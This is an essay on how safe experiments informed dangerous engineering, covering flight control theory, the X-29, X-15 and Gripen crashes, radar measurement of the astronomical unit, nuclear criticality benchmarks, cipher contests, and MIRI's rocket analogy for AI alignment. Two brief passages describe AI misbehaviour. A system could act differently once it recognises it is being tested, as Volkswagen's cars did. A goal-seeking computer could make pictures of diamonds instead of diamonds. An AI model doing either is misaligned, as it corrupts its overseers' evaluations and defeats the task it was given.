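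People used feedback long before they had a theory of it. James Watt began fitting governors to steam engines in 1788. As the engine sped up, two spinning balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. Some engines "hunted", meaning they kept speeding up and slowing down. James Clerk Maxwell did not publish his analysis of when a governor is stable until 1868. Engine builders managed without this theory for 80 years because a hunting engine was usually a nuisance rather than a disaster, and they could adjust the governor and try again.

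The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 was unstable too. The Wrights knew little stability theory, but they understood part of their problem. In 1901 they had flown a single glider wing as a kite and measured how the point where the lift acted moved as the wing's angle changed. Abzug and Larrabee write in *Airplane Stability and Control* that a 1985 analysis by Fred Culick and Henry Jex showed the Flyer was almost unmanageable by anyone but the Wrights, who had trained on their 1902 glider.

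That training consisted of hundreds of short glides. Even so, the longest of the four flights on 17 December 1903 lasted only 59 seconds, and it ended when the aircraft began pitching up and down and hit the ground.

The Wrights did not have a stable design until 1910, when they moved the horizontal tail to the back. Papachristodoulou and Culick (2003), in *Flight Mechanics of the Wright Aircraft 1903-1912*, found that the Wrights' 1909 aircraft was more unstable than the Flyer but easier to fly. They add that the Wrights' success in controlling these machines depended heavily on *damping*, the air's resistance to the aircraft's up-and-down rotation. Damping slows the growth of a deviation, which gives the pilot more time to correct it.

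The Flyer therefore shows that people can fly an unstable aircraft without a theory of stability if its deviations grow slowly enough for a practised pilot to correct them. It is poor evidence about an aircraft whose deviations double before the pilot can react. Such an aircraft needs an automatic controller, and practice on a glider does not teach anyone how to design one.

### Bode's integral

Feedback reduces the effect of some disturbances and amplifies the effect of others. Engineers describe this with the *sensitivity*, S, which is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. If |S| is 0.5 at some frequency, feedback halves the effect of disturbances at that frequency, and if |S| is 2, feedback doubles it.

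Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, discovered that these reductions and amplifications have to balance. For a system with growth rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the rule is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …)

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, and 6.28 radians per second is one cycle per second. ln|S| is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The right-hand side is zero if the system is stable without feedback, so the reductions and amplifications cancel out, but it is positive if the system is unstable, so the amplification outweighs the reduction.

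Stein compares the designer of a controller to a ditch digger, who can choose where to put the dirt but can't get rid of it. The dirt stands for the system's sensitivity to disturbances, which a controller can reduce at some frequencies only by increasing it at others. An unstable system starts with a heap of dirt. This limit applies to every linear controller that stabilises the system and whose response fades at high frequencies, as any real controller's does, so a cleverer design method can't remove it.

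It might seem that a designer could escape by spreading the amplification over an endless range of frequencies, so thinly that nobody would notice. Stein replies that the controller and the aircraft would then have to respond in a precise way even at very high frequencies. Real hardware behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, the *available bandwidth*, Ωₐ. Above that, engineers can guarantee only that the response dies away, so nearly all of the amplification has to fit below Ωₐ. If they spread it perfectly evenly, |S| is

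e^(πp/Ωₐ)

and no controller can make its worst amplification smaller than this.

This explains why it is easy to balance a long stick on your hand and hard to balance a short one. If the stick's weight is all at the top, its growth rate is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a person at about 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12, the formula gives these values:

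| Length of stick | Growth rate (per second) | Time to double | Smallest possible worst amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.8 | 0.38 s | 1.6 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 2.3 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 0.12 s | 4.5 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 0.07 s | 13 |

With the shortest stick, feedback amplifies a hand tremor at least 13-fold at some frequency, so even a small error is likely to make the stick fall.

### The X-29

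The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Air tends to twist such wings until they break, so Grumman, which built the X-29, used composite materials to prevent this. The designers wanted the aircraft to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag. But the point where lift acts moves sharply forwards when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, so the X-29 was highly unstable at subsonic speeds.

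The X-29's centre of gravity was behind the point where extra lift acts, at a distance of nearly 40% of the wing's average front-to-back width. The distance was only 5% and 8% in two earlier unstable research aircraft. According to Stein of Honeywell, which supplied the control system, the growth rate of an uncorrected disturbance reached 6 per second at some speeds and altitudes. Flying the X-29 by hand would have been like balancing a stick about 30 cm long.

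The computers were much faster than a person, but they could not use all of their speed. The motion sensors worked well up to about 120 radians per second, and the hydraulics that moved the control surfaces up to about 70. But the body of the aircraft began to bend at about 40, in a way that changed with the fuel and the load. The computers took readings 80 times a second, which set a similar limit. The available bandwidth was therefore about 40 radians per second.

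Stein assumed that the designers wanted feedback to suppress slow disturbances. In his calculation, |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, which is 3 radians per second, then stays level at a value s up to Ωₐ. The integral of ln|S| over this range is Ωₐ ln s − Ω₁. Setting this equal to πp gives

s = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ) = e^((18.85 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

Stein gives about 1.75. Even if the designers had given up on suppressing slow disturbances, the worst amplification would have been at least 1.6.

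Military engineers usually expressed the requirement as a *phase margin*, which is how much further the corrections can lag, as a fraction of a cycle, before the aircraft oscillates without stopping. The military standard was 45°, or an eighth of a cycle, which corresponds to an s of about 1.31 for a controller like this one. To meet it, the X-29 would have needed roughly twice the bandwidth or a growth rate of about 2.5. The best phase margin Stein could get from a realistic version of his design was 35°.

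Several teams had already tried to design an acceptable controller, using automated methods that did not reveal this limit. They realised only late in the project, after heated arguments, that no such controller could exist. The X-29 flew because officials exempted it from the standard. Engineers later measured its stability in flight, and the results closely matched the calculation.

### Keeping the controller working

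If the X-29's control system had failed, the pilot would have had to eject to survive. Stein writes that even the best electronic equipment fails about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far too often. The X-29 therefore had three digital computers, so that two could outvote one that failed. If each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight, independently of the others, at least two will fail on about one flight in 33 million.

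This calculation does not cover a software mistake, which would affect all three computers at once, so voting would not detect it. Engineers added three backup channels that used simpler control laws and analogue electronics. As with the double contingency principle in nuclear plants, the protection depended on failures being independent.

When the X-29 first flew in December 1984, engineers had run many hours of simulation but were still unsure about some details of takeoff and landing, when the control laws changed. In later tests with the nose steeply raised, NASA found that the aircraft rocked from side to side less than predicted and that its ailerons and rudder worked better. It flew well at angles of up to 40° to the oncoming air. In *Flight testing the X-29*, Smith and Schroeder say the tests also led them to question the military's limits on delays in control systems. Stein counts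 374 test flights without an accident by the time the programme ended in 1992.

Without control theory, a competent team with the same aircraft and computers would have had to guess how strong the controller's corrections should be. Corrections that were too weak would have let the nose swing away, and the delays would have turned overly strong ones into growing oscillations. A first flight based on a guess would probably have lasted a few seconds.

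The team might have done better by making the aircraft stable with weights in the nose, then moving them back a little at a time and adjusting the controller after each flight. This could have worked up to a point, perhaps as far as the mild instability of the aircraft that preceded the X-29. But as the margin shrank, the team would not have known whether a better controller existed or they had reached a limit.

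Some theory of feedback therefore looks close to necessary for a safe first flight at the X-29's full instability. Bode's integral was not necessary, since the X-29 teams had worked on their designs for a long time without using it, though it could have saved them a long search. Stein, who had studied control theory in the 1960s, first came across the version of the integral for unstable systems in a conference talk in 1983.

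### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, some of them to the edge of space. It responded to its controls very differently in thin and thick air, so no single controller setting suited a whole flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an *adaptive* controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own settings.

The MH-96 worked by a kind of automated trial and error. It kept increasing the strength of its corrections until it detected the oscillations that come before instability, then reduced that strength. Nobody had proved that this procedure would always keep the aircraft stable. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes trouble during development with structural vibrations and with the limited speed of the control surfaces. But pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as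 highly as the other two X-15s, especially during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls as Michael Adams climbed through 85,000 feet (26 km). The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading. At its highest point, 266,000 feet (81 km), it was pointing 15° to the right of its path, and on the way down it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate steadily, which prevented him from recovering from the dive. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet (20 km), and Adams died.

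In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 controller on a computer. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the wing control surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and oscillated much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault.

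In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) proved the newer controller stable using a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer looks for a quantity that behaves like the height of the ball in the bowl, then proves that the controller keeps it from increasing. Their design also accounted for the control surfaces' limited range of motion.

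In their earlier paper, Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but a simulation cannot establish that. They chose the 80% loss as a possible cause of the crash and had no recorded flight data from it to check their choice against. Their model also did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. A proof about the controller applies only to aircraft and faults that fit its assumptions.

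The MH-96 was probably not the only cause either. In 2014 NASA reviewed the accident to settle remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) attribute the loss of control to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures and badly designed displays and controls that influenced the pilot's decisions. A controller with a proof would have addressed only some of these problems.

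### When the controls cannot keep up

A controller can stabilise an unstable aircraft only while deviations are small enough. Suppose a deviation grows at a rate of 6 per second, and the control surfaces can push the nose back at no more than 30 degrees per second. If the nose is 5 degrees off, the instability pushes it further away at 6 × 5 = 30 degrees per second, the most the controls can cancel. Any larger deviation grows even with the controls at their limit.

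The control surfaces also have a maximum speed. Stein simulated the X-29 with this limit, and the simulated aircraft handled small commands well. With slightly larger commands, the surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft went out of control.

He sees the same problem in the explosion at Chernobyl. By his estimate, the reactor's power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second at the end, about as fast as a 3-metre stick falls. A person can balance a stick that long, but the reactor's control rods moved too slowly to keep up.

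### The Gripen crashes of 1989 and 1993

The Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, was about half as unstable as the X-29, measured by growth rate. In February 1989, a prototype crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. Saab redesigned the control laws, but on 8 August 1993 the first production aircraft crashed during a display at a festival in Stockholm. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor, although one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns. The same pilot flew both aircraft and survived both crashes.

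*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes the second crash. As the pilot came out of a slow turn, he moved the stick all the way to the right and pushed it forwards to level off. The aircraft rolled about 20° too far. While he was correcting this, the nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed the stick forwards again. The aircraft began to swing from side to side and up and down. After two swings it reared up and lost lift, and he ejected.

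The board blamed shortcomings in the control system for both crashes. The limit on how fast the control surfaces could move was an important factor because it adds a delay that appears only in large movements. For example, surfaces that can turn at 60 degrees per second can exactly follow a command to swing 4 degrees each way twice a second, which requires a top speed of about 50 degrees per second. Swinging 10 degrees each way at the same frequency would require about 126 degrees per second, so the surfaces lag by about 41° of a cycle, which would use up nearly all of a 45° phase margin.

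Saab's engineers Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) wrote that the Gripen's control system typically had that margin, but that it shrank drastically when the control surfaces reached their speed limit. A pilot who sees the aircraft respond late can then make matters worse by moving the stick further, which commands even more movement from the surfaces. Engineers call the result a *pilot-induced oscillation*.

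The pilot had little warning. In most older aircraft, pilots can feel the controls gradually get worse as the aircraft approaches its limits. Statens haverikommission found that the Gripen flew normally until it suddenly became uncontrollable. A warning light showed when the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, but engineers had delayed all such warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms, without analysing how the delay affected each one. In one second, an uncorrected deviation growing at half the X-29's rate increases 20-fold. Test pilots had also moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight, so simulated landings demanded less of the control surfaces.

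The designers knew that control surfaces can move only so fast, and feedback theory already explained why delay is dangerous. But they had not ensured that the whole system, including a pilot making large, sudden movements, stayed within the range where their controller worked. They learned of the problem from the first crash, but their first repair was inadequate.

For its next repair, Saab added 11 software filters. FlightGlobal reported that the filters limited the effect of the pilot's stick movements when the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, which removed the delay. Stein had predicted after the first crash that any such redesign would have to give up some performance because of Bode's integral. The new software worked, and Saab had delivered 30 Gripens by the end of 1996.

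## How much safe experiment stood behind each theory

Saab's engineers had a sound theory of feedback, wind tunnels and a simulator, but they still learned what was wrong with the Gripen's controls only from a crash. Calling aircraft control a case of "theory first" leaves out most of that testing. The same is true of spaceflight, nuclear criticality and cryptography, where people made many measurements, most of them cheap, before the dangerous use.

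### Centuries of watching the planets

Astronomers tested celestial mechanics for about 350 years before anyone tried to send a craft to the Moon. Planets follow the same laws as a coasting spacecraft, and a wrong prediction about a planet harms nobody.

Tycho Brahe measured the planets' positions for more than twenty years in the late sixteenth century, without a telescope, usually to within one or two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). His observatory cost, by some estimates, about 1% of the Danish crown's income. Johannes Kepler then tried to fit a circular orbit to Tycho's positions for Mars, and his best attempt was off by up to 8 arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Earlier astronomers' measurements were often off by that much, so he could have kept the circle if he had been using their data. Tycho's measurements were accurate enough to rule it out, and Kepler eventually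 arrived at the ellipse.

According to Ohio State University's *Astronomy 161*, Kepler calculated that Venus would cross the face of the Sun in 1631, and Jeremiah Horrocks predicted a second crossing in 1639, which Kepler had missed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that spot on the first night he looked, and a wrong prediction would only have wasted his evening.

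Astronomers could not learn everything about how spacecraft move by observing planets. Sunlight and leaking gas pushed Mariner 4 measurably off course, but a planet is far too heavy for either to matter.

### How far away is Venus?

By the 1950s astronomers knew the shape of the solar system much better than its size. From the planets' periods they could calculate every distance as a multiple of the *astronomical unit*, the average distance from Earth to the Sun, but the length of that unit in kilometres was uncertain. Engineers needed that length because the change in speed a rocket gives a craft, in kilometres per second, does not depend on the size of the solar system.

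In 1938 Willem de Sitter derived a value of 149,453,000 km for the astronomical unit (quoted in Muhleman, 1963, *The Relationship Between the System of Astronomical Constants and the Radar*). In 1950 Eugene Rabe got about 149,530,000 km from the motion of the asteroid Eros.

Radar settled the length of the astronomical unit in 1961. Suppose a radio signal bounces off Venus and returns after 390 seconds, or 195 seconds each way. Radio waves travel at 299,792 km/s, so Venus is 58.46 million km away. If celestial mechanics puts Venus 0.3908 astronomical units away at that moment, the unit is 58.46/0.3908, or 149.6 million km. Celestial mechanics also gives the other planetary distances in astronomical units, so one accurate measurement is enough to convert them all to kilometers.

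Shapiro's *Radar Determinations of Planetary Motions* lists values for the astronomical unit from two American teams, a British one and a Soviet one. They run from 149,596,600 to 149,598,600 km, a range that includes the modern value of 149,597,871 km. Rabe's figure was wrong by about ten times the error he had stated.

People who worked on the radar measurements disagreed about how much difference this made to a flight. Solomon Golomb of JPL thought that with the old value, Mariner 2 might have missed Venus by more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Launching Probes to Venus, NASA Had to Figure Out Exactly Where*. The Press' *Research on Space* (1961) reports a claim from Jodrell Bank, the British observatory, that radar would cut the error on a Venus flight from 20,000 miles (32,000 km) to 2,000 miles (3,200 km).

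A rough check gives a figure between the two. Venus was about 58 million km from Earth when Mariner 2 passed it. De Sitter's value was too small by one part in 1,030, which would put Venus 56,000 km from its true position relative to Earth. Golomb remembered the error in de Sitter's value as larger than it was, so his estimate looks high. But Mariner 2 passed Venus at about 35,000 km, and an error of 56,000 km could have more than doubled that distance or sent the craft into the planet.

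The radar teams also made mistakes. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory thought it had detected Venus in 1958, and Jodrell Bank seemed to confirm the result in 1959. Lincoln then failed to repeat it with a more powerful radar, and both teams turned out to have been looking in the wrong place. These mistakes did no harm because no spacecraft depended on their figures.

Once spacecraft began to reach other planets, they supplied better data than observations of the planets had. Astronomers had used observations of Mercury from 1767 to 1937 to estimate the mass of Venus to within about 0.34%. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Radio Tracking of Mariner II and Its Scientific Implications* explains that the laboratory got a more accurate figure by tracking Mariner 2 for two ten-hour sessions.

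### Thousands of critical experiments

Fermi's team built thirty small test piles before it built Chicago Pile-1. The bomb designers also had measurements. Trinity Atomic's *Criticality Experiment and Accident Reports* lists an April 1945 Los Alamos report on how neutrons multiply in small spheres of bomb material, dated three months before the first nuclear explosion.

Laboratories have since built and measured thousands of assemblies that were critical or close to it. The 2025 edition of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* describes 5,184 such configurations. Such experiments killed people at Los Alamos and Sarov, but most harmed nobody, and the field could always carry on.

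Engineers need this record because a computer program that calculates the multiplication factor, k, is only as good as its data on how each material scatters and absorbs neutrons. They check the program by *validation*, which means comparing its results with measurements from similar systems. The average difference is the program's *bias*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* explains how to turn the bias and its uncertainty into the highest calculated k that a plant may have:

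limit = k̄ − Us − safety margin − margin for untested conditions

Here k̄ is the average k that the program calculates for experiments that were critical, s measures the uncertainty, and U depends on the number of experiments. In the guide's example, the program gives values from 0.985 to 1.013 for 25 experiments whose true k was 1. The average is 0.99983, s is 0.01056 and U is 2.292, so k̄ − Us is 0.9756. The analyst can be 95% confident that the program would calculate a k above 0.9756 for at least 95% of similar critical systems.

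The example then subtracts 0.02 for safety and 0.03 because the plant differs somewhat from the experiments, which leaves a limit of 0.9256. A tank with a calculated k of 0.94 is very probably subcritical, but it exceeds the limit and would be rejected. Fewer experiments mean a lower limit. With ten experiments and the same scatter, U would be 2.911 and the limit would be 0.0065 lower.

If a plant's conditions lie more than about 10% outside the tested range, the guide generally calls for more experiments rather than a bigger margin. The newer *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (Clarity, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) still derives the bias from laboratory experiments that resemble the intended use.

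### A fuel with too few experiments

Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than 5%. Many new designs need *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. The physics of fission is the same at both levels, and the programs can calculate k for either, but regulators do not trust those calculations for every new fuel.

Enrichments up to 8% present little difficulty, because many experiments have used low-enriched uranium in water. There is little evidence for other designs. In *HALEU Transportation and Fuel Cycle Licensing and the DNCSH Project*, Barto and Algama count about 430 HALEU experiments among the roughly 5,000 in the handbook. Only about 19 of the 430 seem relevant to reactors that do not use ordinary water, and 11 of those 19 date from before 1980.

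One of the new fuels comes as graphite pebbles full of TRISO particles, which are grains of uranium fuel coated in carbon and silicon carbide. Program libraries include data on how silicon carbide scatters slow neutrons, but Barto and Algama list no measurements that test those data. The Department of Energy (2024) reports that even for some of the best experiments on this fuel, the calculated k varies significantly in arrangements relevant to transport.

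Companies therefore have to ship less at a time. A 55-gallon drum can currently carry about 350 pebbles, and the calculated k for that load in a hypothetical accident is only 0.6. A reactor that produces 400 megawatts of heat would need about 700 fresh pebbles a day, or two drums. Fuller drums might be safe, but nobody has the measurements to show it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory notes that companies can already transport any fuel in small quantities, so the lack of measurements mostly costs money.

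The US government is funding work to close the gap in criticality benchmarks for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Algama, Barto and Wieselquist (2024), in *DOE/NRC Criticality Benchmark Safety Support for HALEU (DNCSH)*, put the budget at $60 million. The first 16 projects cost about $17 million. Nine turn existing experiments into benchmarks, and the other seven are new experiments. According to Shaw, Metwally and colleagues (2025), in *Participation in and Assessment of the Second DNCSH Public Workshop*, the first results were due for expert review in April 2026 and others in 2027. The American Nuclear Society's *Los Alamos researchers test TRISO transportation* reports that Los Alamos has also run an experiment, THETA, to support shipments of TRISO pebbles for the reactor company Kairos Power.

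Reactor developers test their own designs similarly. In June 2026 Antares Nuclear brought its small Mark-0 reactor to criticality at almost zero power, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Criticality testing milestone for Westinghouse's eVinci reactor* (2026) reports that Westinghouse did the same for its eVinci design that August. These tests check the calculated k while there is hardly any heat to remove. They don't check effects that appear only at high power, such as the xenon at Hanford.

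### Contests to break ciphers

Cryptographers can test a cipher by attacking it before anyone relies on it. In 1997 NIST invited the public to submit replacements for DES. It accepted fifteen designs, and for more than two years cryptographers, many of whom had submitted rival designs, tried to break them. They broke one, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose the cipher now called AES.

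Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how large its safety margin is. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block in ten rounds. In 2000, the best attacks could break seven rounds, and that is still the limit, except for attacks on the full cipher that are only a few times faster than trying every key.

NIST ran a similar contest for public-key schemes that could resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 entries in 2017, and researchers broke several within weeks. Others lasted much longer, including SIKE and Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that had become a finalist. In February 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to find a key for the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. NIST published the first three standards from the contest in August 2024.

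The attackers in these contests worked for years without endangering anyone's secrets, and they tested the actual algorithms rather than scale models. But Rainbow survived for 17 years before it was broken, so a long record of failed attacks is not conclusive, especially for a design that few people have studied closely. The contests also don't test the equipment that will use the winning algorithm, where mistakes like those in WEP can make a good cipher useless.

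### Wind tunnels, simulators and imitation aircraft

When the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced less lift than they had expected from published tables, they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings in it.

NASA had far less room for error with the Space Shuttle, which no pilot could fly without its computers. Its first flight to orbit, in April 1981, carried two astronauts. By then engineers had run tens of thousands of hours of wind tunnel tests, and in 1977 pilots had landed a prototype, Enterprise, five times after releasing it from the back of a jumbo jet.

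On the fifth landing, Enterprise began to oscillate just above the runway as the pilot tried to correct its path. NASA investigated with a *variable-stability aircraft*, one that engineers can program to handle like another. It was an F-8 jet whose computer could add a delay between the pilot's commands and the aircraft's response. Pilots landed the F-8 with different delays, and longer delays led to similar oscillations. Engineers then designed a filter that weakened the effect of rapid stick movements, and installed it before the Shuttle went into orbit.

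A ground simulator is safer than an F-8, but because its pilot is in no danger, he may handle the stick more gently than in flight, as Saab's test pilots did. The simulator also reproduces only the behaviour that engineers have programmed into it. Flying a real aircraft that imitates the new one close to a runway solves the first problem but not the second.

### When a safe result transfers

Results from a safe experiment apply to the dangerous use if the same laws govern both, the relevant dimensionless quantities are equal, the real case lies within the tested range, and the system does not respond to being tested. Each condition can be hard to check.

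Le Verrier's career shows how hard it is to know that the same laws hold elsewhere. After his success with Neptune, he found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it did not exist. In 1915, Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy, about 43 arcseconds a century, with a new theory of gravity that differs most from Newton's near the Sun. Astronomers could not have foreseen this from the motion of Uranus or Neptune. By luck, the error was too small to matter to an early space probe.

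*Dimensionless quantities* are ratios whose values do not depend on the units used. Two matter most in a wind tunnel:

Reynolds number = ρvL/μ

Mach number = v/c

Here ρ is the density of the air, v its speed, L the length of the aircraft, μ the air's viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and c the speed of sound. If both numbers are the same for a small model as for the full-sized aircraft, air flows around the two in the same pattern.

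If engineers test a one-tenth scale model in ordinary air at the speed of the real aircraft, the Reynolds number is ten times too low. Making the air ten times faster would correct it, but for an aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second, the tunnel would have to run at twice the speed of sound. Engineers can instead compress the air to ten times its normal density, which hardly changes its viscosity or the speed of sound. The US government's aviation research agency built a tunnel for this purpose in the early 1920s.

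Sometimes no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions of a flight. The Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere at about 25 times the speed of sound, heating the air enough to break up its molecules. On the first flight, the nose tended to rise more than tunnel tests had predicted. To hold it down, the computers had to lower a flap at the tail about twice as far as expected, and the crew survived because the flap could move further still.

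It may not be clear whether a new case lies inside the tested range. Suppose k depends on five properties of a fuel shipment, and experiments have covered low, medium and high values of each. Those values can be combined in 3⁵, or 243, ways, and 25 experiments can cover only about a tenth of them. Each property of a new shipment may be within the tested range even though no one has tested a similar combination. HALEU has this problem because experimenters have tested its enrichment level and graphite separately, but seldom together.

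Some machines, unlike planets or uranium, behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Tests on weaker AI systems could mislead in the same way if the systems can tell that they are being tested.

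The contests to break ciphers also come close to failing this condition. A cipher cannot react to an attack, but an intelligence agency that finds a weakness has good reason to keep it secret and let the cipher pass. The designers of DES kept a method of attack secret for years, so a lack of published attacks is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

### Choosing the right experiment

In all four fields, people combined theory with experiment rather than calculating first and testing afterwards. Theory was valuable largely because it showed which safe experiments were relevant to the dangerous use. A team with no theory of airflow would probably have tested its model at the aircraft's own speed and trusted the result. Without celestial mechanics, an echo from Venus would have given little more than the distance to Venus that day.

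Criticality analysts can measure how relevant an experiment is to a planned shipment. They calculate how much k would change in each if each item of nuclear data were slightly wrong, then work out how closely the resulting uncertainties in the two values of k are correlated. A correlation of 1 means that the same data errors affect both equally, so the experiment is an excellent check on the shipment. An experiment with a correlation near 0 is almost no help. Analysts usually look for at least 0.8 or 0.9. An experiment may therefore qualify even if it looks nothing like a drum of pebbles, and a close resemblance doesn't guarantee that it will.

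## The argument from rockets to AI

Criticality analysts can calculate whether an experiment is relevant to a planned shipment because the same theory of fission covers both. AI developers have no comparable theory for determining which tests on today's systems are relevant to a superintelligence. Researchers at MIRI have warned about this problem for more than a decade, often using rockets as an analogy.

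### The 2015 essay

On 31 December 2015 MIRI published *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, by Nate Soares, now its president. Soares asked readers to imagine people who had built aircraft before they understood calculus or celestial mechanics, and who wanted to land a crew on the Moon. They would need engineers to make sure the rocket survived its launch and the crew could breathe. They would need to choose a landing site, which might mean building telescopes first. They would also have to find a path from the Earth to the Moon, a problem Soares called *rocket alignment*.

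He saw the same division in AI. Safety engineers can make software easier to inspect and design it to fail gracefully. Moral philosophers can help decide what people should use a powerful AI for. Alignment theorists, such as those at MIRI, try to work out how to make such an AI act as intended at all.

Soares allowed that a civilisation without calculus might reach space after many years of trial and error, but it would then find that it still did not know how to reach any particular place. He also imagined people under permanent cloud who could see only the Sun and the Moon. They might understand how things move on the ground without learning that the same laws hold in space.

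As a first benchmark for alignment theory, Soares asked whether you could program an extremely powerful computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible, if it had an internet connection, an automated factory and a great deal of money.

One reader replied that people already program machines to do physical tasks. But a factory robot uses methods its programmers chose, whereas this computer would have to find its own, including some its programmers had never considered. If it judged its success through a camera, it might find that pictures of diamonds were easier to make than diamonds. Soares thought solving this problem would complete a large share of alignment research.

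### Alfonso and Beth

In October 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a similar world, where people have aircraft and rockets but no calculus or theory of gravity. Their rockets usually explode. Alfonso, who trusts ordinary engineering, still thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials.

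Alfonso has read that evil spirits might take over "spaceplanes" and turn them on their makers. Beth worries instead that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon or anything else in the sky. She doesn't think it matters much which country or company launches first.

Alfonso suggests pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon and letting the pilot adjust. When Beth objects, he suggests aiming at where the Moon will be on arrival, and then adding steering fins. Beth admits that she cannot prove these plans will fail, but even her simplest calculations suggest that they will, and real conditions are unlikely to make the trip easier. When she asks Alfonso to sketch his rocket's path, he can only say that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She says a plan that vague can't be refuted but has roughly no chance of working.

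Actual figures support her claim about the first launch. A crewed spacecraft leaves for the Moon at about 10.8 km/s and would arrive in ten hours if gravity did not slow it. The trip takes about three days, and in that time the Moon moves about 265,000 km along its orbit. Engineers who aimed for the Moon's position ten hours after launch would miss by more than 200,000 km.

After a few misses, they would also learn roughly how long the trip takes and could aim further ahead, so Beth's estimate of roughly 0% is reasonable only for a single attempt.

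### The cannonball and the tiny vectors

Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody travels to the Moon by cannon. Neither of them knows that firing the ball horizontally at 7.9 km/s would put it in orbit. It would fall 4.9 metres in the first second, while the ground curved away beneath it by the same amount.

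The cannonball stands for an AI that preserves its goals when it rewrites itself or builds a successor. MIRI calls such systems *tiling agents*, because each version repeats the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor. Researchers wanted to know whether they could describe even an idealised agent that reliably preserves its goals in this way.

The institute also studies how to add up huge numbers of tiny vectors, which is the beginning of integral calculus. Suppose a stone falls for ten seconds, speeding up by 10 metres per second each second. If you treat its speed as constant during each one-second step and add up the distances, you get 450 metres. Steps of a tenth of a second give 495 metres, and steps of a hundredth give 499.5. The sums approach the true answer, 500 metres, as the steps shrink.

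This work stands for reasoning under *logical uncertainty*, which means being unsure of something that follows from what you already know because you have not worked it out. The definition of π determines its trillionth digit, so standard probability theory treats an ideal reasoner as already certain of it. But someone who has not done the calculation can only give each possible digit a one in ten chance. According to Soares, existing theories of rational agents assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so these theories do not fit any AI that people could build.

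Alfonso mistakenly pictures a pilot who cannot add vectors fast enough to correct the course. Soares had met the same misunderstanding about AI, when people thought he expected a particular system to fail because it mishandled logical uncertainty. He wanted tools for describing real agents at all, as calculus lets people describe curved paths when their existing tools cover only straight ones.

### Why start with unrealistic problems?

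The dialogue builds on Yudkowsky's 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. In the talk, he proposes testing whether people understand a problem by asking whether they could write a program to solve it with unlimited computing power.

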